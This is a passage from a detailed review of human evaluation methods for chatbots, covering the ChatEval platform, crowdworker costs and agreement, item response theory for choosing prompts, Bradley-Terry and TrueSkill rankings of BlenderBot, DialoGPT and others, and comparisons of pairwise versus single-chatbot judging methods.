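2. The ChatEval team checked the submission by hand.
3. A program computed four automatic scores: variety of wording, BLEU-2, the embedding average and perplexity.
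4. The researchers chose the baselines. For each prompt, three crowdworkers saw the two chatbots' replies and picked the better one or declared a tie. If the replies were identical, the program recorded a tie without asking anyone.
5. If the researchers agreed to make the results public, the chatbot got a profile page with its description, all its replies and charts of its results. Another page showed several chatbots' replies to the same prompts.
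6. Later researchers could choose the chatbot as a baseline for their own.

ChatEval worked from text files, so it needed access to a model only to compute perplexity. Google could have entered Meena by uploading 200 replies, without releasing the model. If the invented chatbots Alder and Birch had both answered the same ChatEval prompt set, anyone could have compared them.

The automatic scores were less useful. Liu and colleagues had shown three years earlier that BLEU-2 and the embedding average were poor predictors of how people judge a reply.

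Sedoc and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they thought it distinguished chatbots better than ratings do. They may be right, but one of their arguments is weak. They point out that nearly all the chatbots in the dataset behind ConvAI2 scored within one standard deviation of each other. A standard deviation describes how much individual ratings vary, and the average of 100 ratings varies only a tenth as much as a single rating. Two chatbots' average scores can therefore differ reliably even when they are well within a standard deviation of each other.

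### Where the prompts came from

ChatEval began with four evaluation sets of 200 prompts each. Three let researchers compare their results with earlier work: the questions Vinyals and Le had written, a sample of tweets and a sample of film subtitles.

Sedoc and colleagues proposed the fourth set as the standard. It came from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, in which people had knowingly talked with one of three chatbots. The ChatEval team removed messages that were too short or ambiguous to answer, drew 200 of the rest at random and collected human replies to them for comparison. They preferred this set because a test should reflect how a chatbot will be used. Tweets are a good test only for a chatbot meant to answer tweets, and most people who type to a chatbot know it is a program.

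Realistic prompts don't necessarily distinguish chatbots well, though. In their ten-system study on the platform, Lee and colleagues checked how closely the verdicts on each prompt followed the overall result. The connection was weak for more prompts in the preferred set than in either Vinyals and Le's questions or a newer set of three-turn openings from a website for learners of English. Many of the randomly chosen tweets and film lines were also uninformative.

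### What a comparison cost

Comparing two chatbots on one set took 600 judgements at a cent each. The researchers who submitted the chatbot paid $7.20, including $1.20 in fees. An earlier description by Sedoc and colleagues (2018) gives the price as $6, apparently without the fees.

The price was low because crowdworkers were paid little. *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020), which describes experiments run with ChatEval's code, reports that crowdworkers took about a minute to make ten comparisons. They therefore spent about six seconds reading each prompt and its two replies and choosing between them, and earned about $6 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

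Other researchers have since paid much more. In the 2023 round of DSTC, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues paid about $15 an hour. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023), in which crowdworkers talked with models that moderate arguments, reports paying about $18 an hour. The 600 judgements for a ChatEval comparison take about an hour in total, so paying $15 an hour would have raised the price of a comparison to only about $18 including fees, which a lab that can afford to train a chatbot can also afford.

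Some crowdworkers answered carelessly. In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) compared each worker's judgements with those of the other workers and discarded workers who showed no reliable agreement with the rest. The discarded workers had supplied about 7% of the judgements. According to the appendix, keeping them would have increased the standard error by only 10%.

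Careless crowdworkers may have become a bigger problem since 2019. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues used a pool of crowdworkers who had already done similar work, and report that agreement was close to random without this pool. A platform that paid any crowdworker a cent per judgement might therefore get much worse data now than ChatEval did then.

Even after the team removed careless workers, the rest often disagreed. Sedoc and colleagues found kappas between 0.2 and 0.54 over 18 experiments, with ties included. Agreement depended on how vague the prompt was and how similar the two chatbots were. The 2019 paper calls the statistic Cohen's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, while Sedoc and Ungar give the same range for Fleiss' kappa, which doesn't. One of the labels is probably wrong, so these figures may not be comparable with kappas from other papers.

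The results were more consistent than one might expect from the kappas. The appendix lists two comparisons between the Neural Conversational Model and CakeChat, a newer chatbot from the company Replika. The Neural Conversational Model won both, by 1.31 and 0.72 on the scale that Sedoc and Ungar used. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the difference between the two figures could be chance.

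### Which prompts tell chatbots apart

Sedoc and Ungar applied item response theory to ChatEval's judgements. Exam designers use this statistical method to find questions that distinguish strong students from weak ones. It uses the same set of answers to estimate both how able each student is and how informative each question is. Sedoc and Ungar replaced the student with a pair of chatbots and the exam question with a prompt.

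They first added up the three verdicts on each prompt. A vote for chatbot B counts as 1, a vote for chatbot A as −1 and a tie as 0, so the net rating runs from −3 to 3. These examples are from their paper:

| Prompt | Reply from A | Reply from B | Verdicts | Net rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are you a leader or a follower? | A leader | follower | tie, tie, tie | 0 |
| tell me something about your house? | my house is bigger than yours. | i'm not sure | A, A, A | −3 |
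| spiderman | i'm not batman | spiderman spiderman | A, B, B | 1 |

The model then gives the probability that the net rating u will be at least c:

P(u ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − b)))

Here θ is how much better B is than A, and it is the same for every prompt. The other two numbers describe the prompt. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which B has an even chance of reaching c, and each value of c has its own b. The discrimination α is how sharply the result depends on which chatbot is better.

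Two made-up prompts show what α does. In both, c is 1, meaning that B comes out ahead, and b is 0.

| | B is worse (θ = −1) | Equally good (θ = 0) | B is better (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B comes out ahead if α = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Chance that B comes out ahead if α = 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The better chatbot usually wins on the first prompt. Results on the second prompt are little better than chance, but they cost just as much to collect.

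According to Sedoc and colleagues, "tell me something about your parents ?" was a useful prompt, while "my name is david . what is my name ?" was not. Sedoc and Ungar explain that a prompt doesn't help compare two chatbots if both handle it about equally well. Weak chatbots of the time dodged hard questions with replies such as "I don't know", and strong ones did equally well on easy questions. To separate two good chatbots, a researcher needs a hard question such as "what is the purpose of being intelligent ?"

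Some prompts are uninformative because they lack context, such as a tweet that reads, in full, "Not really". Others are near copies, such as a second version of the name question that uses the name John instead of David. Sedoc and Ungar found that they could drop six of the 200 prompts because the verdicts on them closely followed those on other prompts.

To test how many prompts a comparison needs, the researchers used 19 of 20 comparisons to find the most informative prompts, then tried these on the remaining one. The best 100 prompts gave as precise a result as all 200, while 100 random prompts gave a clearly less precise one. On a set of 1,000 film lines, 150 were enough. Choosing prompts this way would halve the price of a standard comparison to $3.60, although someone must first pay for judgements on the full set.

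The best prompts for comparing strong chatbots differed from the best ones for weak chatbots, so a fixed list becomes less useful as chatbots improve. For example, any current language model can tell David his name, so that prompt no longer helps to distinguish between them. Sedoc and Ungar propose updating the choice of prompts as new judgements come in. But then two papers may report win rates on different prompts, which is the problem ChatEval was meant to solve. Their results would be comparable only if both reported θ and estimated it from a shared pool of judgements, which is another reason to keep the data in one place.

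### Whether one reply is enough

ChatEval's judges saw one reply at a time, so they couldn't penalise the Neural Conversational Model for claiming to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in another. They would also give good ratings to a chatbot that repeated the same appealing reply to 40 prompts.

Lee and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it has more statistical power than live conversation. Its power is good for the price. If all 200 prompts produce a winner, a chatbot with a 60% chance of winning each prompt has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead. If a third of the prompts end in ties, it needs about a 62% chance of winning each of the rest for the same chance of a significant lead.

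They also argue that many chatbots of the time were in effect "sentence level language models" that could not plan or reason. This was reasonable in 2020 but no longer holds, because current models can follow a plan over many turns.

Their other defence is the correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single utterances and ratings of whole conversations. It comes from *A Dataset of Topic-Oriented Human-to-Chatbot Dialogues* (2018), which describes more than 2,500 conversations between ten chatbots and 500 volunteers in the first ConvAI competition. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) later found a weaker correlation. Crowdworkers scored each of a chatbot's replies from 0 to 2, and the researchers averaged the scores for each conversation. These averages had a correlation of 0.45 with other crowdworkers' overall ratings of the same conversations, and 0.34 with their ratings of how deeply each conversation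 went into its topic. The averages therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in overall ratings and 12% of the variation in depth ratings.

Neither study tested ChatEval's method. Both scored replies from a chatbot's own conversations, while ChatEval's prompts come from conversations that the chatbot had no part in. Both also calculated their correlations across individual conversations. ChatEval averages over 200 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so its ranking of whole chatbots might match people's preferences more closely than the correlations of 0.45 and 0.6 would imply. A direct test would compare a ranking of chatbots by single replies with a ranking of the same chatbots by live conversation.

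Some evidence suggests that the two rankings would differ. On Vinyals and Le's questions, Sedoc and Ungar found the Neural Conversational Model slightly ahead of both DialoGPT and BlenderBot, two of the best public chatbots of 2020. The leads were 0.22 and 0.35, with margins of error of about 0.25, so they could be due to chance, but after five years of progress the older model should have scored well below the newer ones. Sedoc and Ungar note that single prompts may be unfair to BlenderBot, whose developers designed it for longer conversations.

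*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, credits ChatEval with filling a gap in the field but finds it too rigid for judging live interaction.

### How a team could flatter its chatbot

Another possible explanation for the old model's good results is overfitting. Sedoc and Ungar suspect that the model may do better on these questions than it would on similar ones. Any team that submitted to ChatEval could have overfitted its model deliberately, because all the prompts were public.

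Sedoc and colleagues planned to guard against this by running the top chatbots on other evaluation sets. This required a working copy of each chatbot, but the submission form made the links to code and parameters optional. That allowed closed models into ChatEval but made them hard to check. Nobody can tell from a text file whether the chatbot wrote all the replies itself or somebody generated ten for each prompt and kept the best.

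Teams also chose their own baselines, and Sedoc and Ungar's results show how much that choice can matter. CakeChat beat a model trained on tweets by 0.53, and a model trained on film subtitles beat CakeChat by 0.46. The subtitle model should have beaten the tweet model by about 1, but the two came out level. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, since each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.3. Still, the developers of the subtitle model could have reported a lead if they had chosen CakeChat as the baseline, or a draw if they had chosen the tweet model.

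Finally, teams could decide whether to publish. In the 2018 version, a team could ask for a delay until its paper came out, but every chatbot would then become available as a baseline. In the 2019 version, a chatbot became available only if its developers agreed. Teams could also run ChatEval's software privately before submitting. These options probably made researchers more willing to try the platform, but they also let teams hide their failures, so the public results would tend to show chatbots at their best.

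The operators could have fixed all these problems by keeping some prompts secret, requiring a comparison with the current leader and publishing every result. But each rule would have given teams another reason not to submit, and ChatEval had no prize money or deadline to attract them. Sedoc and colleagues hoped that competitions would adopt the platform, as the annual machine-translation workshop had adopted a similar tool, Appraise.

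### Toolkits for running one's own evaluation

Several other tools help researchers evaluate chatbots, but most leave the choice of method to the user. Sedoc and colleagues considered Facebook's ParlAI the closest to ChatEval. Li and colleagues compare several such tools with their own, LEGOEval.

| Tool | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatEval | Fixed evaluation sets, one method of comparison, and an archive of replies and judgements | Judges don't talk with the chatbots they compare |
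| ParlAI | Software for sharing, training and evaluating chatbots, including with crowdworkers | Chatbots built with other software need extra programming |
| DialCrowd | Templates for a few standard evaluations | Researchers have to set up the web service and post the tasks themselves |
| LEGOEval | Building blocks such as instruction pages, chat windows and surveys | Each study's results go into a separate database |

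Li and colleagues complain that ChatEval works only for specific chatbots and doesn't generalise. It's hard to see why it would work only for some chatbots, since any program that can answer 200 prompts can produce a text file of its responses. The complaint is fairer if it's about the method, because researchers can't use ChatEval to find out which chatbot is more empathetic or which one people enjoy talking to.

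LEGOEval can handle both questions. Li and colleagues set up their repeat of the comparison between BlenderBot and Meena with only about 20 lines of code. If a team publishes such code, another team can run the same evaluation. But because LEGOEval makes every design easy, it gives researchers no particular reason to choose the same one, whereas ChatEval offered less freedom so that its results would be comparable.

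### What became of ChatEval

Sedoc and colleagues don't report how many chatbots other teams submitted. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) has the best available count of chatbots. ChatEval's data for Vinyals and Le's questions covered 11 chatbots and two sets of human replies, with 59 comparisons and more than 33,000 judgements. Its data for the three-turn openings had 21 comparisons and just over 13,000 judgements.

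These chatbots were probably not outside submissions. In the published experiments, the researchers trained the chatbots themselves, downloaded them or, for the Neural Conversational Model, used replies that its developers had released. At $7.20 each, all 80 comparisons would have cost $576, so the price is unlikely to have kept many teams away. But it did worry Sedoc and colleagues, who noted on the project's code page that Amazon Mechanical Turk "is not free" and that they were looking for funding.

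Competitions adopted ChatEval, as its developers had hoped, but used it to test automatic metrics instead of chatbots. The 2021 round of DSTC asked teams for metrics that match human judgement, and two of its five test sets came from ChatEval. The best of nine teams reached a rank correlation with human judgement of 0.30 on Vinyals and Le's questions and 0.46 on the three-turn openings. All nine did better on the openings, perhaps because the longer context makes it clearer what a good reply would be. The ChatEval data were already public, so a team that guessed they would be used could have prepared for them, although Zhang and colleagues call the test sets hidden.

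The 2023 round reused the ChatEval data and put its leaderboard on the ChatEval site. For the 2025 round, DSTC's call for participants, *The Twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, listed a ChatEval address for the evaluation track, but by then the organisers were handling submissions and leaderboards on Codabench, a general competition platform. The track had a deadline and a public ranking, but Mendonça and colleagues report that 11 teams registered and only three participated.

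The 2025 round is the site's last known use. Sedoc and colleagues wrote the site's code, and its public record begins in June 2018 and shows a change as late as April 2024. The team put the raw judgements on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where files remain available only while somebody maintains the accounts. It is uncertain whether the site and those files still work in late 2026. The DSTC datasets may be a safer source for the judgements.

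Searching for ChatEval by name can also turn up an unrelated method from 2023 with the same name. SourcePulse's *ChatEval by thunlp* describes it as a system in which several language-model judges debate the quality of a response before scoring it, and its main developers appear to be at Tsinghua University. A recent paper that reports "ChatEval scores" may therefore not have used human judges.

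## Ten chatbots tested under one protocol

ChatEval depended on other teams submitting their chatbots, but a single team can also collect chatbots and run every comparison itself. Lee and colleagues did this in 2020 with ten chatbots and five of ChatEval's evaluation sets, for about $1,300. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the study is still worth examining because the team published the vote shares for every pair, so anyone can check how much the ranking depends on the analysis.

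### Which chatbots met

Lee and colleagues chose chatbots that other researchers could get and run. This ruled out Meena and GPT-3, but not BlenderBot or DialoGPT. As far as they knew, nobody had compared those two before.

| Chatbot | Description | Evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | Facebook's chatbot, 2.7 billion parameters | All five |
| DialoGPT | Microsoft's chatbot, 345 million parameters | All five |
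| Controllable | Facebook model tuned to ask questions and repeat itself less | All five |
| ConvAI2 (seq2seq) | Simple network trained on Persona-Chat | Questions, tweets, three-turn openings |
| Transformer | Small network trained on everyday dialogues | Questions, breakdown challenge, tweets |
| OpenNMT (subtitles) | Simple network trained on questions in film subtitles | Questions, breakdown challenge |
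| CakeChat | Replika's chatbot, trained on tweets | Questions, three-turn openings |
| OpenNMT (Twitter) | Simple network trained on tweets | Questions |
| ConvAI2 (memory network) | A baseline from the ConvAI2 competition | Three-turn openings |
| DC-NeuralConversation | Network trained on film subtitles | Film lines |

"Questions" is the set that Vinyals and Le wrote, and "breakdown challenge" is the one that ChatEval's developers preferred. The film set has 1,000 prompts and the others have 200 each. Every set came with human replies, which the judges compared with the chatbots' replies.

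None of the five sets was used to test all ten chatbots. The three-turn openings suited only chatbots that could use earlier turns. For DC-NeuralConversation, Lee and colleagues used replies that its developers had already published, which covered only the film lines. Comparing every pair of chatbots on every set would have taken 225 comparisons, and the study made 69. Nine of the 45 possible pairs were never compared.

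### What it costs to add a chatbot

Comparing n chatbots on k evaluation sets takes this many comparisons:

k × n(n − 1) / 2

At ChatEval's price of $7.20 a comparison, comparing ten chatbots with one another would cost $324 per set, and adding an eleventh would cost another $72. Comparing twenty would cost $1,368 per set, and comparing a hundred would cost more than $35,000. The film set costs five times as much because it has five times as many prompts.

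Testing all ten chatbots on all five sets would therefore have cost about $2,900. Lee and colleagues say their approach isn't prohibitively expensive, which is true for ten chatbots at a cent per judgement. But a field that produces dozens of chatbots a year could not keep comparing every new one with every old one, especially if the judges were paid better. It would need a way to estimate how two chatbots compare with each other from their results against other chatbots.

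### From votes to strengths

Lee and colleagues first calculated each chatbot's win share, with and without ties, as the annual machine-translation workshop did. They also counted how many opponents each chatbot beat, whatever the margin.

They then used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns all the pairwise results into one strength, θ, for each chatbot. The probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

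P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its decided comparisons with chatbot B. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in strength:

θ_A − θ_B = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

If B also beats chatbot C 60% of the time, A is about 0.81 stronger than C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. With many chatbots, no set of strengths matches every result exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

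Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, because adding 5 to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that the same preferences can come from judges who like all the options or judges who dislike them all. She also explains that two sets of pairwise results can be combined only if they share at least one option.

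Microsoft developed the other method, TrueSkill, and used it to rank players on Xbox Live. It estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then updates both after each result. A surprising win changes the estimates more than an expected one. *Spot The Bot* (2020) also ranks chatbots with TrueSkill. In its tests, two chatbots talk with each other, and crowdworkers mark whether they think each speaker is a person or a bot, or that they are unsure. The speaker that seems more human wins.

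### BlenderBot in first, fourth or fifth place

On Vinyals and Le's questions, BlenderBot beat eight of its nine opponents, which included two sets of human replies. It ranked first by number of wins, and DialoGPT ranked fourth, behind both sets of human replies. But TrueSkill ranked BlenderBot fourth and the Bradley-Terry model fifth, and both ranked DialoGPT higher. Votes in matchups with the six other chatbots explain most of the difference.

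| Opponent | BlenderBot's win share, without ties | DialoGPT's win share, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53% | 65% |
| Controllable | 52% | 76% |
| CakeChat | 53% | 60% |
| OpenNMT (subtitles) | 52% | 63% |
| OpenNMT (Twitter) | 55% | 83% |
| ConvAI2 (seq2seq) | 49% | 79% |
| Average | 52% | 71% |

BlenderBot won more pairings, but by tiny margins. A count of wins treats 52% and 83% the same, while Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill give more weight to the larger lead. BlenderBot beat DialoGPT directly by 40% to 36%, with 24% ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

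Counting wins is the least defensible of the three methods, since a single vote can turn a narrow loss into a full win. But Bradley-Terry also has trouble fitting these results. BlenderBot narrowly beat DialoGPT, and DialoGPT beat ConvAI2 by 72% to 19%, so by the formula BlenderBot should have won about 81% of its decided votes against ConvAI2. It won 49%, and no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. Lee and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry gave smaller standard errors than TrueSkill and attributed this to its stronger assumptions, but smaller errors are no advantage if those assumptions are wrong.

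### How much depended on the prompts

The published votes differ greatly between the evaluation sets. A difference counts as significant in this table if its p-value, the probability of a lead at least that large when judges have no preference, is below 0.05.

| Evaluation set | Votes for BlenderBot / DialoGPT / tie | Chatbot pairs with a significant difference | Chatbots that people's replies significantly beat |
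|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40% / 36% / 24% | 15 of 28 | 6 of 8 |
| Breakdown challenge | 29% / 30% / 41% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Tweets | 32% / 32% / 36% | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Film lines | 36% / 38% / 26% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Three-turn openings | 79% / 10% / 11% | 14 of 15 | 6 of 6 |

BlenderBot and DialoGPT were about even on all four sets of single prompts, but BlenderBot won easily on the set that gave the chatbots three turns of conversation. Lee and colleagues conclude that BlenderBot makes better use of earlier turns. That is plausible, but BlenderBot's network was also about eight times as large, and the team had to write its own version of the program that feeds earlier turns to DialoGPT. A mistake in that program would have hurt DialoGPT only on the three-turn set.

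Lee and colleagues also write that BlenderBot and DialoGPT generally did significantly better than the other chatbots. This was true of BlenderBot on the three-turn openings, where it significantly beat every other chatbot, but on single prompts it did so in only 2 of 14 pairings with chatbots other than DialoGPT.

The p-values seem to be one-sided, because evenly split votes have p-values near 0.5 instead of 1. With 69 pairings, about seven would then look significant even if all the chatbots were equally good, though chance is very unlikely to produce all 36. At least one p-value is probably a misprint. On the breakdown challenge, DialoGPT's 51% to 35% lead over Controllable has a p-value of 0.36, but its smaller lead over the Transformer, 46% to 35%, has a p-value of 0.00. The count of 1 in 10 is therefore probably too low.

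The strangest results were for tweets, where the real replies of Twitter users tied with the weakest chatbot, ConvAI2, at 36% of the votes each, and lost to DialoGPT by 32% to 41%. DialoGPT surely did not converse better than people in 2020. Replies to tweets often make sense only to someone who knows both users, and the judges did not know them.

Lee and colleagues computed an item-total correlation for each prompt to find out which ones were useful. The correlation is high if the chatbot that wins on that prompt is usually the overall winner. Many of the tweets and film lines had low correlations.

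Sedoc and Ungar prefer item response theory for this purpose, because item-total correlation ignores how good the chatbots are. They found that prompts that barely separated chatbots under their method also had low item-total correlations. Extra context doesn't always make a prompt useful. In one example, a speaker asks whether something was useful, hears "Yes" and answers "Ok", after which almost any reply will do.

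A low correlation doesn't always mean that a prompt is bad. If the chatbots in a set are about equally good, the overall results are mostly noise, and no prompt can correlate strongly with them. The tweets might have a higher correlation if the chatbots varied more in quality. Lee and colleagues concentrated on the questions and the three-turn openings because those prompts had higher validity. This was sensible, but BlenderBot also did best against DialoGPT on those sets. A team that wanted to favour a chatbot could select sets in the same way, which is a good reason to choose them before collecting the votes.

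### The 54 wrong choices

Lee and colleagues were suspicious of BlenderBot's only defeat on the questions, 35% to 37% against ConvAI2. They read the replies and found 54 cases in which a judge picked the clearly worse one. Seven of the study's roughly one thousand judges made all 54 choices, and on average those seven agreed with other judges less often than expected by chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the seven guessed at random, though they acknowledge that among so many judges a few could do this badly by chance. They conclude that ConvAI2's win does not hold.

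The votes support this conclusion less than it seems. Each pairing had about 600 judgements, so BlenderBot received about 210 votes and ConvAI2 about 222. If all 54 wrong choices favoured ConvAI2, removing them would leave BlenderBot ahead by 210 to 168. But judges who guess pick the better reply about half the time, so removing every vote by those seven judges could take about as many from BlenderBot and leave it slightly behind. Even at 210 to 168, BlenderBot would have only 56% of the votes, far below the 81% that the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

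Lee and colleagues also looked for bad judges in this pairing because its result surprised them. They published no similar check of BlenderBot's surprising wins, such as its 40% to 30% win over one set of human replies. If researchers check only the results they doubt, their corrections will tend to move the ranking towards what they expected. Sedoc and Ungar's rule for discarding careless judges is fairer because it applies to every pairing.

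### Whether a ranking can survive low agreement

Lee and colleagues found significant differences despite kappas of only 0.1 to 0.5. This is possible because kappa measures whether judges agree about particular prompts, while the ranking depends on which chatbot they prefer overall. If every judge has a 60% chance of preferring chatbot A, whatever the prompt, two judges will agree 52% of the time. This is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Yet 600 votes would split about 360 to 240, a lead that would almost never occur if the judges had no preference.

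In the study, BlenderBot beat the human replies by 40% to 30%. The lead was significant, even though the three judges gave the same verdict on only 29 of 200 prompts (a kappa of about 0.03).

Random votes, like the spam from ConvAI2's volunteers, shrink a chatbot's lead but don't reverse it if there are enough votes. If half the votes are random, a true win share of 70% shows up as about 60%.

This reassurance holds only if the noise is similar in every pairing, and it probably wasn't. In DialoGPT's pairings with the six other chatbots on the questions, all three judges agreed on 398 prompts, where chance would produce about 288. In BlenderBot's seven pairings with chatbots, they agreed on 165, where chance would produce 166. BlenderBot's kappas in these pairings range from −0.04 to 0.06, below the range Lee and colleagues report, so they may have calculated kappa differently.

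More noise in BlenderBot's pairings would explain why its win share stayed near 50% against almost every opponent, including opponents of very different quality. It would also give BlenderBot a mediocre score under the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't distinguish a chatbot that is only slightly better from one whose judges were guessing. Judges may also have had different tastes, since BlenderBot's replies averaged 16.3 words and DialoGPT's 8.1. The vote shares alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

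Later work suggests that differences in taste and careless votes can both matter. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 votes from a public ranking of 64 models and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved by five places, one up and one down. They also asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. The students still agreed little, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.27, so low agreement doesn't prove that judges are careless.

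Lee and colleagues cite *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019), which recommends reporting correlations between judges as well as kappas. In one example, three experts rated picture captions from 1 to 4. The kappa was only 0.52, but a correlation measure reached 0.98, because when the experts disagreed, the same ones consistently gave higher ratings. Strictness can't explain disagreement in a pairwise comparison in the same way, since a strict judge still has to say which reply is better. When Lee and colleagues computed correlations, a sizeable share of their judges correlated negatively with the rest. Amidei and colleagues' defence of low kappas therefore does little to justify the disagreement in this study.

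### What the protocol left to the analyst

The shared protocol settled one comparison. Given three turns of context, the tested version of BlenderBot produced better replies than the tested version of DialoGPT. It won the vote 79% to 10%, and would still have won if every tie had counted for DialoGPT. On single prompts the two were hard to separate, which readers could not have learned from the papers that introduced them.

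The order of the other chatbots is less certain, partly because the protocol did not specify how to handle ties in the Bradley-Terry model. Analysts can drop ties or count each as half a win for both sides. Cattelan prefers a model that treats a tie as a third outcome. In her example, where 303 students compared universities, this model changed the estimates very little, but most of those comparisons had fewer ties than the chatbot comparisons.

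Ties alone don't explain why Lee and colleagues' Bradley-Terry ranking puts BlenderBot fifth, below the Transformer. If each tie counts as half a win, BlenderBot's win shares on the questions add up to 4.7 out of 9 and the Transformer's to 4.3. Because the two faced each other and the same eight other opponents, with about equal numbers of votes, the standard model has to rank BlenderBot higher. Dropping the ties gives the same order. Lee and colleagues may have removed some votes or used a different version of the model, but they don't say whether they did either. They promised to release their code and evaluations. With the individual votes, another researcher could, without paying for new judgements, find out which step moved BlenderBot to fifth.

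## BlenderBot measured by different methods and in different settings

Lee and colleagues tested every chatbot the same way, but a different test might have produced a different ranking. Several teams have studied this, mostly with versions of BlenderBot. Smith and colleagues judged the same chatbots by five methods and found that no method was best for every comparison. A team at Emory University proposed counting specific faults instead of asking for ratings or preferences. Two other researchers argued that the usual instruction to "just chat" tests little except small talk. The chatbots in these studies are obsolete, but researchers still disagree about the methods.

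### Four related chatbots and five methods

Smith and colleagues deliberately chose chatbots that were hard to tell apart. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three close relatives:

- the same network without the setting that made it write at least 20 tokens per reply (the length comparison)
- a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters (the size comparison)
- an equally large network trained only on Reddit posts, without BlenderBot's later training on conversations (the fine-tuning comparison)

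In conversations with people, the crowdworker and the chatbot each spoke six times. The researchers collected judgements in five ways:

1. Paired replies: a crowdworker chats, sees a reply from each of two chatbots at every turn and picks one. The conversation continues from that reply.
2. Paired conversations: a judge reads two finished conversations side by side and picks a speaker, as in ACUTE-Eval.
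3. Paired self-chats: the judge does the same with conversations that each chatbot held with itself.
4. Single replies: a crowdworker chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
5. Overall ratings: the same crowdworker rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

The questions were which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The last two methods don't compare chatbots directly, so the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher. This table shows how often BlenderBot won.

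| Comparison | Question | Paired replies | Paired conversations | Paired self-chats | Single replies | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length | Interest | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
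| Size | Interest | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | Interest | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

The results differ most on whether fine-tuning made BlenderBot sound more human. The fine-tuned BlenderBot won 93% of the time with paired replies but only 54% with paired conversations, which could be due to chance. A team that used only paired conversations might have concluded that fine-tuning made no difference.

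### Why the methods disagreed

Smith and colleagues suggest that a crowdworker in the middle of a conversation easily notices a reply that makes no sense, especially next to one that does, while someone who reads the whole conversation later has less at stake and may skim past it. The network without fine-tuning often gave such replies. The crowdworkers' written reasons fit this explanation. Those who chose BlenderBot often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose the other network tended to mention a subject it had brought up, such as Paris or a bubble bath.

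BlenderBot clearly beat a chatbot with shorter replies in all three paired methods, because longer replies stand out most when two chatbots appear side by side. People who talked with one chatbot at a time hardly noticed the difference, and marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 71% of the other chatbot's.

The size comparison produced smaller differences, and BlenderBot's lead was largest in the overall ratings. The researchers suggest that slight differences in quality become visible only over a whole conversation. Chance could also explain much of the pattern, because each win rate for paired replies came from only about 40 conversations. With that sample, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

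Part of the gap between 93% and 54% comes from the way the researchers counted. For paired replies, they ignored the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won most of the other five. Taking the majority magnifies a lead. If the turns were independent, a chatbot that won 60% of them would win 68% of such conversations, and one that won 80% would win 94%. When all six turns are counted individually, BlenderBot's 93% on humanness falls to 81%. That is still far above 54%, so the two methods do disagree, but their percentages aren't directly comparable.

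A harmless habit can also affect a score. On the first turn, crowdworkers preferred BlenderBot's reply to the smaller version's only 26% of the time, probably because BlenderBot was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Smith and colleagues left out the early turns because this separated the chatbots better. That was reasonable in a study of methods, but in an ordinary comparison researchers should choose the turns, like the prompts, before they collect votes.

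A more basic problem is that nobody knows the correct win rates. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better than the related models, so they took a higher win rate to mean a more sensitive method. But a method that exaggerates the appeal of long replies would also give BlenderBot a higher win rate. People normally talk with one chatbot at a time, so the single-chatbot methods may have correctly shown that the longer replies made little difference to users' enjoyment.

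Smith and colleagues advise choosing the method according to how the chatbots differ. They recommend paired replies if one chatbot may fail to make sense, paired conversations if the difference builds up gradually or concerns a general pattern such as length, and single-chatbot ratings if the chatbots are alike except for a slight difference in quality. This advice is sensible for a developer who knows what changed between two versions, but less useful to someone comparing chatbots from two companies, who may not know how they differ until after the test. The researchers also tried mixing votes from paired replies and paired self-chats in a ratio of one to five. The mixture gave BlenderBot 81% on humanness in the length comparison and 65% in the fine-tuning comparison, so it avoided the worst failures but was never the most sensitive option by a clear margin.

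### Ratings that changed from day to day

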